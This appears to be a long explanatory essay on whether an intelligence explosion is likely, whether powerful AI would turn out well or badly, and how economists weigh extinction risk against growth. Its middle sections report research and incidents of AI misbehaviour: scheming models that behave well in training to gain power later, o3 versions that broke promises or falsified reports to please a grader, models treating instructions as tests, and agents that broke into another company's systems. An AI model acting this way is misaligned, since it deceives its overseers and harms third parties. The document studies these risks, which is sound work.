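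From his reading of history, Hanson thought the next transition could have the world economy doubling in weeks or months. But he rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion inside one project that left everyone else behind.

Both men can point to evidence since then. Modern AI did need a vast amount of human knowledge, as Hanson expected, and several companies have stayed close together at the front. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months. But a few general methods account for much of the progress, and AI now does part of its own development. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, so the current gap might not stay reassuring.

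### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. He thinks this claim needs unusually strong evidence because growth of that kind rarely lasts. Good ideas get harder to find, any step that doesn't speed up becomes a bottleneck, and physical limits eventually apply. He adds that computers have improved exponentially for decades, while their performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved at a much steadier rate. In his view, philosophers who defend the hypothesis mostly assume rather than show that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the next system.

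Defenders of an intelligence explosion have a good answer to Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That increase is only about four doublings of research effort, while chip density doubled roughly twenty times over the same period. So r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort, was around 5, far above 1, even though ideas became much harder to find. The estimates of r for AI software already include this effect.

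The point about steady performance is harder to answer. One reply is that the growth model describes an explosion in the amount of research, which doesn't require any AI to become cleverer. But that doesn't show that intelligence itself would take off, and Thorstad's doubts about that seem reasonable. His demand for strong evidence carries less weight against a modest forecast, such as Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up. That speed-up needs eight or nine doublings of software quality, a much smaller claim than growth that continues until machines are far beyond human understanding.

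### What counts as an explosion?

Some of these people disagree because they define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, though they admit that the term is hard to define precisely. Davidson means a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year, with no new hardware. Tadepalli requires acceleration that never stops, but doesn't say how fast it has to be.

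Suppose AI makes software progress five times as fast, but progress doesn't accelerate any further. Two years of progress would then take about five months, which Chan and colleagues would call an explosion. If software had been doubling every 4.5 months, it would now double about 13 times a year. That is roughly a 10,000-fold improvement, which falls short of Davidson's threshold. Tadepalli wouldn't count it as an explosion because the acceleration has stopped.

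Conversely, if λ exceeds β by only 0.01, progress accelerates forever in the model, as Tadepalli requires. But software has to double 100 times before the pace doubles once, which would take about 27 years. Nobody would experience that as an explosion, and software would probably hit its physical limits before then.

Someone who puts the chance of "an intelligence explosion" at 60% and someone who puts it at 10% may expect much the same future but define the term differently. For a government trying to prepare, a fivefold speed-up matters far more than an endless acceleration that takes decades to notice.

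### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could resolve the disagreement between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which brought 22 people together in April and May 2023. The eleven in the "concerned" group were experts on AI or its risks, and the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two more such experts. They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. Although this is a different question from whether there will be an intelligence explosion, their answers depended heavily on how quickly they expected change.

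For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several of those who changed their forecasts gave reasons unrelated to the discussion, such as politicians' new interest in AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

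The two groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, fairly close to the sceptics' 30%.

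Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and put little faith in theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement fifteen years earlier, with less evidence available.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, and its absence would make the concerned group worry less, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The two groups mostly cared about different things.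 The concerned group watched progress in alignment research, while the sceptics watched for lethal technologies and for AI that actually seeks power. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what experts in general believe. The institute's newest survey, from spring 2026, has a broader panel and finds wide uncertainty among the experts. Their forecasts for 2040 give a 65% chance that AI's effect will be on the scale of electricity or smaller.

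### Evidence that would separate the camps

A company could test the argument about chips by randomly assigning very different computing budgets to similar research teams and comparing how many useful improvements each team finds. If a team with a tenth of the chips did nearly as well, Davidson would look right. If it found about a tenth as many improvements, an explosion driven by software alone would look very unlikely. Companies could also check how often results from small experiments hold up in their largest models.

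The link between automation and the speed of research will become clearer without any experiment. If the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic rises from 26% to 80% and overall progress is still less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, that would be strong evidence for bottlenecks. If progress sped up sharply while spending on chips grew no faster than before, that would be hard for the sceptics to explain. When AI enters a field with few recorded examples, Davidson should expect it to learn from a small sample, while Reed should expect it to need years of data collection.

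A handful of companies hold most of this evidence. Chan and colleagues say that to estimate r properly, researchers need to know how those companies divide their spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report this. Tadepalli's results suggest that the reports should also include the cost of running a leading model at a fixed level of performance. Reporting would have to start well before AI does all the research, because in Chan and colleagues' central case progress is ten times as fast only 17 months after that.

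## If very powerful AI arrives, is a good or a bad outcome more likely?

An intelligence explosion would bring very powerful AI sooner, but someone sure that such AI is coming still has to work out how it is likely to behave. The figures of 0.7 for a very good outcome and 0.1 for a very bad one were only examples. Research leaders at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, would more than reverse them. In *The Problem*, they put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. LeCun puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. Both positions need an argument for such lopsided odds.

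### Few goals have a place for people

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that hardly any of the goals an AI could end up with would leave people alive and well. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page that accompanies the book, gives the example of an AI whose goal is symmetry. People would serve this goal to some extent, because they have fairly symmetrical bodies and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but factories built from the same atoms could make symmetrical objects much more efficiently. Even if some odd standard of symmetry favoured human bodies, cloning the most symmetrical person would meet it better than letting everyone live as they like.

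Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to egg farming. Farmers have no better way to produce eggs than hens, yet many hens live in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. Hens do better only when someone with some power cares about them. The same would apply to an AI with a nicer-sounding goal, such as truth or beauty.

MIRI also uses the argument that Amodei and Häggström disagreed about, that power helps with nearly any goal. Staying switched on does too, and researchers call this instrumental convergence. By this argument, a very capable AI would come into conflict with people even if its goal had nothing to do with them. MIRI therefore calls it a fallacy to infer even odds from "we don't know the specifics", just as it would be a fallacy to give a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning because it will either win or lose.

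Developers don't choose an AI's goal at random, but pessimists answer that training rewards behaviour, and the goal it produces may be a stand-in for the intended one. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page accompanying the book, gives the example of squirrels. Natural selection favoured those that hoarded nuts by instinct because they survived more winters, and they didn't need to understand what winter was. A stand-in can work for a long time and then fail when circumstances change. MIRI points out that the human taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food.

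Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a more cautious version. A "schemer" is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could produce this behaviour, whereas an AI that behaves well for the intended reasons needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith thinks the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it, but he doesn't conclude that training will probably produce one.

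### Training is not a random draw

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost every rule that gets those 992 right gives wrong answers to the rest. If training picked a rule at random, the network would have failed on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

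Networks that fail in this way exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues made some on purpose by rewarding networks for doing badly on new examples. These got almost all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training produced a nearby network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

As with the lists of outcomes, the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The blog post *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with an old puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the line's two ends at random, its distance from the centre or its midpoint. A commenter answers that friendly goals would make up a tiny share under nearly any way of counting. The post's writer replies that, of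 all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution produces legs quite readily.

The commenter also guesses, off the top of their head, that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would have a vanishingly small chance of being friendly. Learning from human text would raise that chance to about 20%, and the further training that companies do would raise it to about 50%. If these figures are anywhere near right, whether an AI is friendly depends almost entirely on its training. The rarity of good goals then means that nobody will get a safe AI by luck, but we can't infer from it how often people who are trying to build one will fail.

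### The case for selection and correction

Optimists think training favours safe systems because developers and customers want them. A program that ignores instructions is hard to sell. Engineers test each model, find faults and retrain it, and millions of users then find more faults. Society also has a decent record with dangerous technology. Nielsen, who takes the risk from AI very seriously, says people have historically been very good at developing guardrails. One of his examples is the hole in the ozone layer, a problem that once frightened him and that a treaty has largely dealt with.

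Modern AI is also already good at interpreting what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best, which refused on the grounds that it would cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad expects such misunderstandings to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

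That answers Russell's example well, but it doesn't reliably predict what a system will do. A con man can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it. MIRI likewise notes that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values.

Bengio doubts that commercial pressure is enough to make AI safe. Fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, also had customers to please, but profit still led them to act against the public interest. He compares instructions for an AI to a contract. Obeying the safety rules doesn't hinder the AI when its main task is easy, but when the task and the rules conflict, an AI searching for the best way to do the task tends to find loopholes, as a good team of lawyers would.

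Correcting a mistake also requires a second attempt. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler observes that if a spacecraft crashes, its owners can spend hundreds of millions of dollars and try again a few years later. Nobody could try again after losing control of a superintelligence. MIRI adds that testing a system when it has no real chance of taking over can't show what it would do if it had that chance, just as watching someone play a board game won't show how they would use real power.

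This objection is strongest if AI jumps from harmless to unstoppable in one step. If ability rises gradually, systems slightly too weak to succeed should try and fail, and developers can learn from those failures. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and never offer a theory that data could refute. This criticism is fair when applied to the argument from the number of possible goals, which makes no prediction about next year's models. But researchers can test whether training selects for the behaviour developers intend or for something that merely resembles it.

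### What does training select for?

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output during training. It usually rewards what the developers intend, and when it does, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves like one that tries to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell the two models apart.

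Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while the company's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then got a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work.

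They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that improved its abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what its documents said about the grader. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

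Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on choices that don't matter, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the late version of the model followed the grader's supposed preference more than the early one, though the rise was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. When the documents set users against the company's leadership instead, the results changed much less over the run. The researchers had checked the method on models trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but did worse with the model trained to please users.

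Training a model to cheat made the effect stronger. When the models chose between two ways of writing a loop, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These results are a serious problem for the argument from selection. In a test that rewarded honesty, the late version would have looked more honest than the early one, so a company choosing by score would have picked the model whose honesty depended more on the reward. But the study also gives some support to the argument from correction, because the researchers found the fault and developed a way to measure it.

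Some of the evidence comes from settings that were not designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity exercise went beyond their assignment and broke into another company's systems.

None of this evidence gives the probability of catastrophe from a far more capable system. The 87% figure is how often one unfinished model broke one kind of promise after unusual training. Højmark and colleagues say their claims hold only for the kinds of task they tested, and they didn't test whether safety training would have removed the tendency. Incidents are also hard to turn into a rate, because runs without problems are rarely reported.

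If companies detect fewer faults in later, more capable models, the models may have fewer faults or may just be better at passing tests. Models sometimes treat a preference stated in their instructions as a test and answer accordingly, which is partly why Højmark and colleagues taught their models about the grader through documents. The evidence is strong enough to reject a tiny estimate of risk that rests only on companies wanting obedient products, but much too weak to support MIRI's 90% estimate, which also requires the faults to become catastrophic and nobody to stop them.

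### Six steps or six dangers

Thorstad sets out a well-known argument by Carlsmith that breaks such a catastrophe into six claims about the world by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
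5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 26%. A long chain makes a catastrophe look unlikely even when every step is probable. (Someone who already assumes that powerful AI has arrived can drop the first two claims, which raises the figure to 41%.)

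The same catastrophe looks likely when one counts the places where it could start. If six companies each build a powerful AI, and each has a 20% chance of losing control of it disastrously, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. The chain calculation also uses 0.8⁶, but as the chance that everything goes wrong rather than the chance that everything goes right.

Both also assume that the six items are independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change your estimate of the others, which is hard to believe. An AI good enough at deception to pass its developers' tests is probably also better than average at avoiding shutdown. Companies use similar training methods, so a flaw that ruins one company's system may well exist in its rivals' too.

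Suppose, for example, that there is a 75% chance that alignment is so hard that all six steps are certain, and a 25% chance that it is easy enough for each step to have only a 20% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all six is about 75%. For the companies, suppose there is a 25% chance that their shared methods are bad, which gives each company an 80% chance of disaster, and a 75% chance that the methods are sound, which gives each company no chance of disaster. Each company's overall risk is still 20%, but the chance of at least one disaster is only about 25%.

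| | If independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps, each 80% likely | 26% | 75% |
| Six dangers, each 20% likely | 74% | 25% |

Carlsmith avoids the problem by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, so the estimates can be multiplied. But those estimates are hard to make, because the fifth step requires imagining a world in which misaligned agents are already seeking power and judging how likely people are to stop them. The product also covers only one route to disaster. A list has its own difficulty, because a narrow escape at one company might frighten the other five into being more careful.

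Looking for the weakest step in the argument is more useful than counting the steps. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't show that a misaligned AI would be misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Instrumental convergence shows that power is useful for many goals, but not that an AI would pursue power at the cost of everything else it was trained to respect.

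MIRI would reply that extinction doesn't require malice or a special desire to rule. A superintelligence that was indifferent to people might destroy them as a side effect of a large project, as builders destroy the crabgrass on a construction site without hating it. This argument holds for an AI with no concern for people at all, but Thorstad's point is that nobody has shown that training will produce one. That gap is a good reason to reject near-certain doom, though it falls well short of evidence that AI is safe.

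### What an explosion would do to the odds

An intelligence explosion would make several of these steps more likely at once. Most obviously, people would have less time to learn from weaker systems. If it takes six months to find and fix a fault, and a new generation of AI arrives once a year, the fix is ready for the next generation. If a new generation arrives every month, the fault may be in six more generations by then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that bigger jumps between releases could remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Losing that chance would bring the world closer to having only the single attempt that MIRI describes.

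Automated research would also require alignment to be preserved through many generations of AI systems. If each system has a 2% chance of giving its successor a serious flaw that would otherwise go unrepaired, the chance of getting through 20 generations without one is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If human reviewers catch and fix half of those flaws, it rises to 82%. But an intelligence explosion would give people less of a role in checking the work, and Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of AI have already become harder to oversee.

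AI wouldn't speed up all defences equally. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

An intelligence explosion could also concentrate power in very few hands. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Within a country, anyone trying to seize power normally needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate. Chan and colleagues warn that fewer people would have to cooperate if AI did those jobs. The argument that companies select for obedience does not make this risk smaller, because a would-be dictator would need a perfectly obedient AI.

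### Could AI make itself safer?

The same automated researchers could work on safety. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems working on their own have already produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. If a company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, assigning 1% of them to safety would provide 200,000, far more than work on it now. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give people useful help before the greatest dangers arrive.

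MIRI thinks that using unaligned AI to align its successors is unsound. The study of reward-seeking supports this worry, because a system trained to satisfy its grader could produce safety research that convinces reviewers whether or not the research is correct. How much this matters depends on how easily people can check the work. An engineer can check an AI's report of a hole in a company's monitoring by trying to exploit the hole. There is no equally simple test of an AI's claim that a far more capable successor will stay honest when nobody is watching. Chan and colleagues say that using AI reliably for oversight is still an unsolved problem.

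Faster safety research also wouldn't speed up everything that safety needs. The work that reduces risk includes discussion inside companies and the public's efforts to understand what is happening, and Ord thinks self-improvement would probably speed up this work less than the work that creates risk. But companies have some control over how they use their automated researchers. A company that had them look for faults in the current system before designing the next one would have better odds of a good outcome than one that did the reverse. It would also release its next model later, so a company in a close race would have a strong reason to skip the checking.

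## If the two probabilities were equal, would benefit and harm cancel out?

Suppose the similar-magnitude argument holds in its strongest form, and transformative AI is exactly as likely to bring the upside as to cause extinction. Benefit and harm then cancel out only if the gain is as large as the loss. A woman whose only wealth is a £300,000 house would be foolish to stake it on a fair coin toss for a second house of equal value, because the second house would improve her life much less than losing the first would damage it.

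### Break-even odds

Let p be the probability of the good outcome and q the probability of the bad one. G is how much better the good outcome is than turning the gamble down, and L is how much worse the bad outcome is. Any other outcome leaves people where they were and adds nothing. The gamble has a positive expected value when

p × G > q × L, which means p/q > L/G

The break-even odds are L/G, the loss divided by the gain. If the loss is ten times the gain, the good outcome has to be more than ten times as likely as the bad one for the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm. The operation that might add ten years to a patient's life or take forty away had break-even odds of 4 to 1.

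G and L are both measured from the present state, including whatever progress people can expect without the gamble. The forecaster who gives a very good outcome a probability of 0.7 and a very bad one 0.1 has odds of 7 to 1. To know whether those odds are good enough, she needs an estimate of L/G, which she can't get from any forecast of what AI will do.

### What is a year of life worth?

Jones estimated both the gain and the loss in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the published version of his 2023 paper. His starting point is that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, meaning that avoiding a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth about $1,000. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

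A year of life can be worth more than everything a person spends in that year, because the first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, while the last few thousand buy things the person could easily do without. Valuing every dollar as if it were the last one spent leaves out most of the benefit of being alive.

Extinction therefore removes six units of value for each year of life. The value of extra wealth depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. Jones's formula for the value of a year of life is 6 + log c when γ is 1, and 7 − 1/c when γ is 2, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

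| Consumption | Value of the year, γ = 1 | Value of the year, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 10.6 | 6.99 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

When γ is 2, the first tenfold rise in consumption adds 0.9, the next adds 0.09 and the one after that adds 0.009, so the total never exceeds 1, however many rises follow. Any γ above 1 produces a ceiling like this.

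If everyone became infinitely rich overnight, they would gain 1 unit a year, while extinction would cost them 6. At equal probabilities, the expected loss would therefore be six times the expected gain, and the gamble would be justified only if great wealth were more than six times as likely as extinction. When γ is 1, the benefit of wealth has no ceiling, so enough wealth can make up for almost any risk.

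### How long should the AI run?

In Jones's simplest model, each year that an AI runs raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society decides at the start how many years to run it.

Running the AI for one more year permanently raises consumption by 10%. The cost is the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, which today is 6 times annual consumption. With a 1% risk, the cost is 6% of consumption, so running the AI is worthwhile. With a 2% risk, the cost is 12%, and society should stop running it at once, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

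As the AI runs, people facing the 1% risk get richer, and a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss from the risk is then 10% of that consumption.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
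| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth accepting for a 55-fold rise in income per person. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

Estimates of the danger vary far more than these two invented risks do, so under the model the best choice for someone with a γ of 1 could be anything from 40 years of AI to none. The model also assumes that consumption stops growing once the AI is off. If consumption would grow by 2% a year anyway, a year of AI adds only 8%, and the highest yearly risk worth taking today falls from about 1.7% to at most 1.3%.

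A person's wealth also matters. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 times yearly consumption to someone with half the American average, but 13 times to someone with twice the average. The poorer person should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth, and the richer one less than 0.8%. The two could therefore want opposite policies even if they agreed about how dangerous AI is.

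The people who run AI companies are very rich, but they are still building AI. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether this is because entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. They also wouldn't bear the whole loss if AI caused harm. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and fall partly on other people.

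### The highest acceptable risk

Jones's second model calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking, so it doesn't require a guess at the actual risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, either everyone dies immediately, or consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years.

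Jones reports only the risks. Dividing the chance of survival by the chance of extinction turns them into break-even odds, shown here in brackets.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% (1.9 to 1) | 93% (0.07 to 1) | 95% (0.05 to 1) |
| 2 | 4.9% (19 to 1) | 7.1% (13 to 1) | 30% (2.3 to 1) |
| 3 | 1.9% (52 to 1) | 2.6% (38 to 1) | 27% (2.7 to 1) |

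When γ is 2, the break-even odds for infinite consumption are 13 to 1, rather than the 6 to 1 of the overnight example, because people would have kept getting richer without AI. Given how much Jones discounts later years, ordinary growth would deliver half the gain anyway. That growth also makes the lives people stand to lose slightly better.

The ceiling also explains why infinite wealth is hardly better than 10% growth. Growth at that rate takes people most of the way to the ceiling within a few decades.

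By contrast, a person with the preferences in the first row, where γ is almost 1, should accept a 93% chance of extinction for a 7% chance of infinite wealth. If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain death is acceptable. Jones calls this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, based on studies of how people behave. Jones doesn't list that value, but his formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10% for 10% growth. The break-even odds are then nearly 9 to 1, so the forecaster's 7 to 1 would not be enough.

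### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

The ceiling limits how good a year can be, but not how many years a person can have. When γ is 2, money can add at most 1 unit to a year already worth 6, whereas an extra year of life adds 6 or 7. People lack time to enjoy what they already have. As Jones writes in the slides, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone."

Jones says that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units". Suppose AI cuts each person's yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes from 1% to 0.5% but adds a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction. Each person's total yearly risk of dying is about the same as before, so from a purely selfish point of view any extra wealth is a net gain.

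With half the deaths, the forecaster needs a ratio of 2.3 to 1 when γ is 2, and hers is well above that at 7 to 1. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probabilities were 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. That ratio of 2 to 1 is just short of 2.3 to 1, though outcomes the researchers would call "on balance good" would add something to the gain.

Her decision therefore depends heavily on whether AI would double the human lifespan, and how soon. In Jones's model, the death rate falls on the day AI arrives. If it fell 30 years later, the same calculation would put the acceptable risk at about 22% instead of 30%, and the break-even odds at about 3.7 to 1. Those odds are still far more favourable than the odds for wealth alone.

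The birth rate makes a bigger difference. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each moment and keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a larger population. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, and births fell by as much as deaths, the population would grow at the same rate as before. The longer lives would then add nothing to total welfare in his formula, and the acceptable risk would drop from 30% back to 7.1%. A person thinking only about their own future would still value the extra years, so the 30% makes more sense as an individual's answer than as a planner's.

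The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) lets AI change the birth rate as well, which creates a related problem. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 52%, and with faster growth it eventually passes 100%, which is absurd. harsimony then makes extra people count for less as the population grows, just as extra money counts for less as people get richer. One version of this change gives an acceptable risk of 36%, and a stricter one gives 8%.

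The 36% is hard to trust because that version of the model uses the logarithm of the population and sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value the model gives to extinction, so the people alive today add no value at the start. But the spread from 8% to 52% shows how much the result depends on the value of additional people, which economic data can't determine.

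### Giving the future more weight

Jones discounts the future in the main results, so a year of life a century from now counts for much less than one today. Discounting less has two opposite effects.

If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls. When γ is 2, it drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. This is because extinction destroys the whole future, while ordinary growth would eventually have made people almost as well off as infinite wealth could.

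If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. This increase depends on the assumption that the birth rate stays fixed, which makes it a weaker argument for taking the gamble than it seems. With fewer deaths, the population grows half a percentage point faster every year, forever, and the huge populations of the distant future now count almost fully. In Jones's example, the future with AI is worth about 11 times as much as the future without it.

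He replies that permanent population growth isn't essential. Suppose the same number of people are born every year, nobody discounts the future, and AI doubles life expectancy. The population doubles and then levels off, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare should accept a risk of up to 50%. This example doesn't need permanent growth, but its result still depends on the population doubling. If half as many people were born each year, the population would be the same size as before, and the planner should accept no risk for the longer lives.

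### Is extinction worse than the deaths it contains?

In his calculations, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He admits that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risks.

If 1% of a town's 100,000 people die each year and just as many are born, the town still has 100,000 people a century later. In a second town, nobody dies of ordinary causes, but every year there is a 1% chance that a disaster kills everyone. The yearly risk to each resident is the same, yet after a century there is a 37% chance that anyone is left.

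*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) expresses this difference as a formula. A selfish person discounts the future by the sum of two risks, their own death and human extinction, and has no reason to care which one happens. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants subtracts the birth rate from that sum, because descendants can outlive them. If births balance ordinary deaths, that leaves only the risk of extinction, which no descendants would survive.

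The paradox in the paper's title is that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their reason to invest in preventing it. This works against the more obvious effect that a larger danger is worth more to remove.

Their argument doesn't include a figure for how much worse extinction is than the deaths it involves. If it is twice as bad, L doubles and so do the break-even odds, to 26 to 1 for infinite wealth and 4.6 to 1 for wealth with longer lives. The forecaster's 7 to 1 would still be enough in the second case. If extinction is four times as bad, that case requires more than 9 to 1, and she should refuse. Counting all the people who would never be born could raise the required odds much further.

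One could also argue that the loss is smaller than Jones assumes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives AI systems a weight between 0 and 1 in society's welfare. A weight of 0 treats AI as only a tool, so whatever it consumes for its own ends is a pure loss. A weight of 1 treats AI systems as humanity's descendants, whose consumption counts as much as ours. Someone who chose 1 might not see a world of thriving machines and no people as a loss, but that assumes the machines would have welfare.

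### A much lower limit

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives far stricter limits on extinction risk than Jones does. In its main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% a year and AI raises growth to 30%. A planner should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, or break-even odds of about 356 to 1. The limit is about 0.001% when γ is 2 and about 45% when γ is 1.

Most of the gap comes from the value of a year of life. Jones chose a value that matches what American policymakers pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set the value of life to zero at bare subsistence and use the formula to calculate it at higher levels of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive, and that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption when γ is 1.5. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17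 million.

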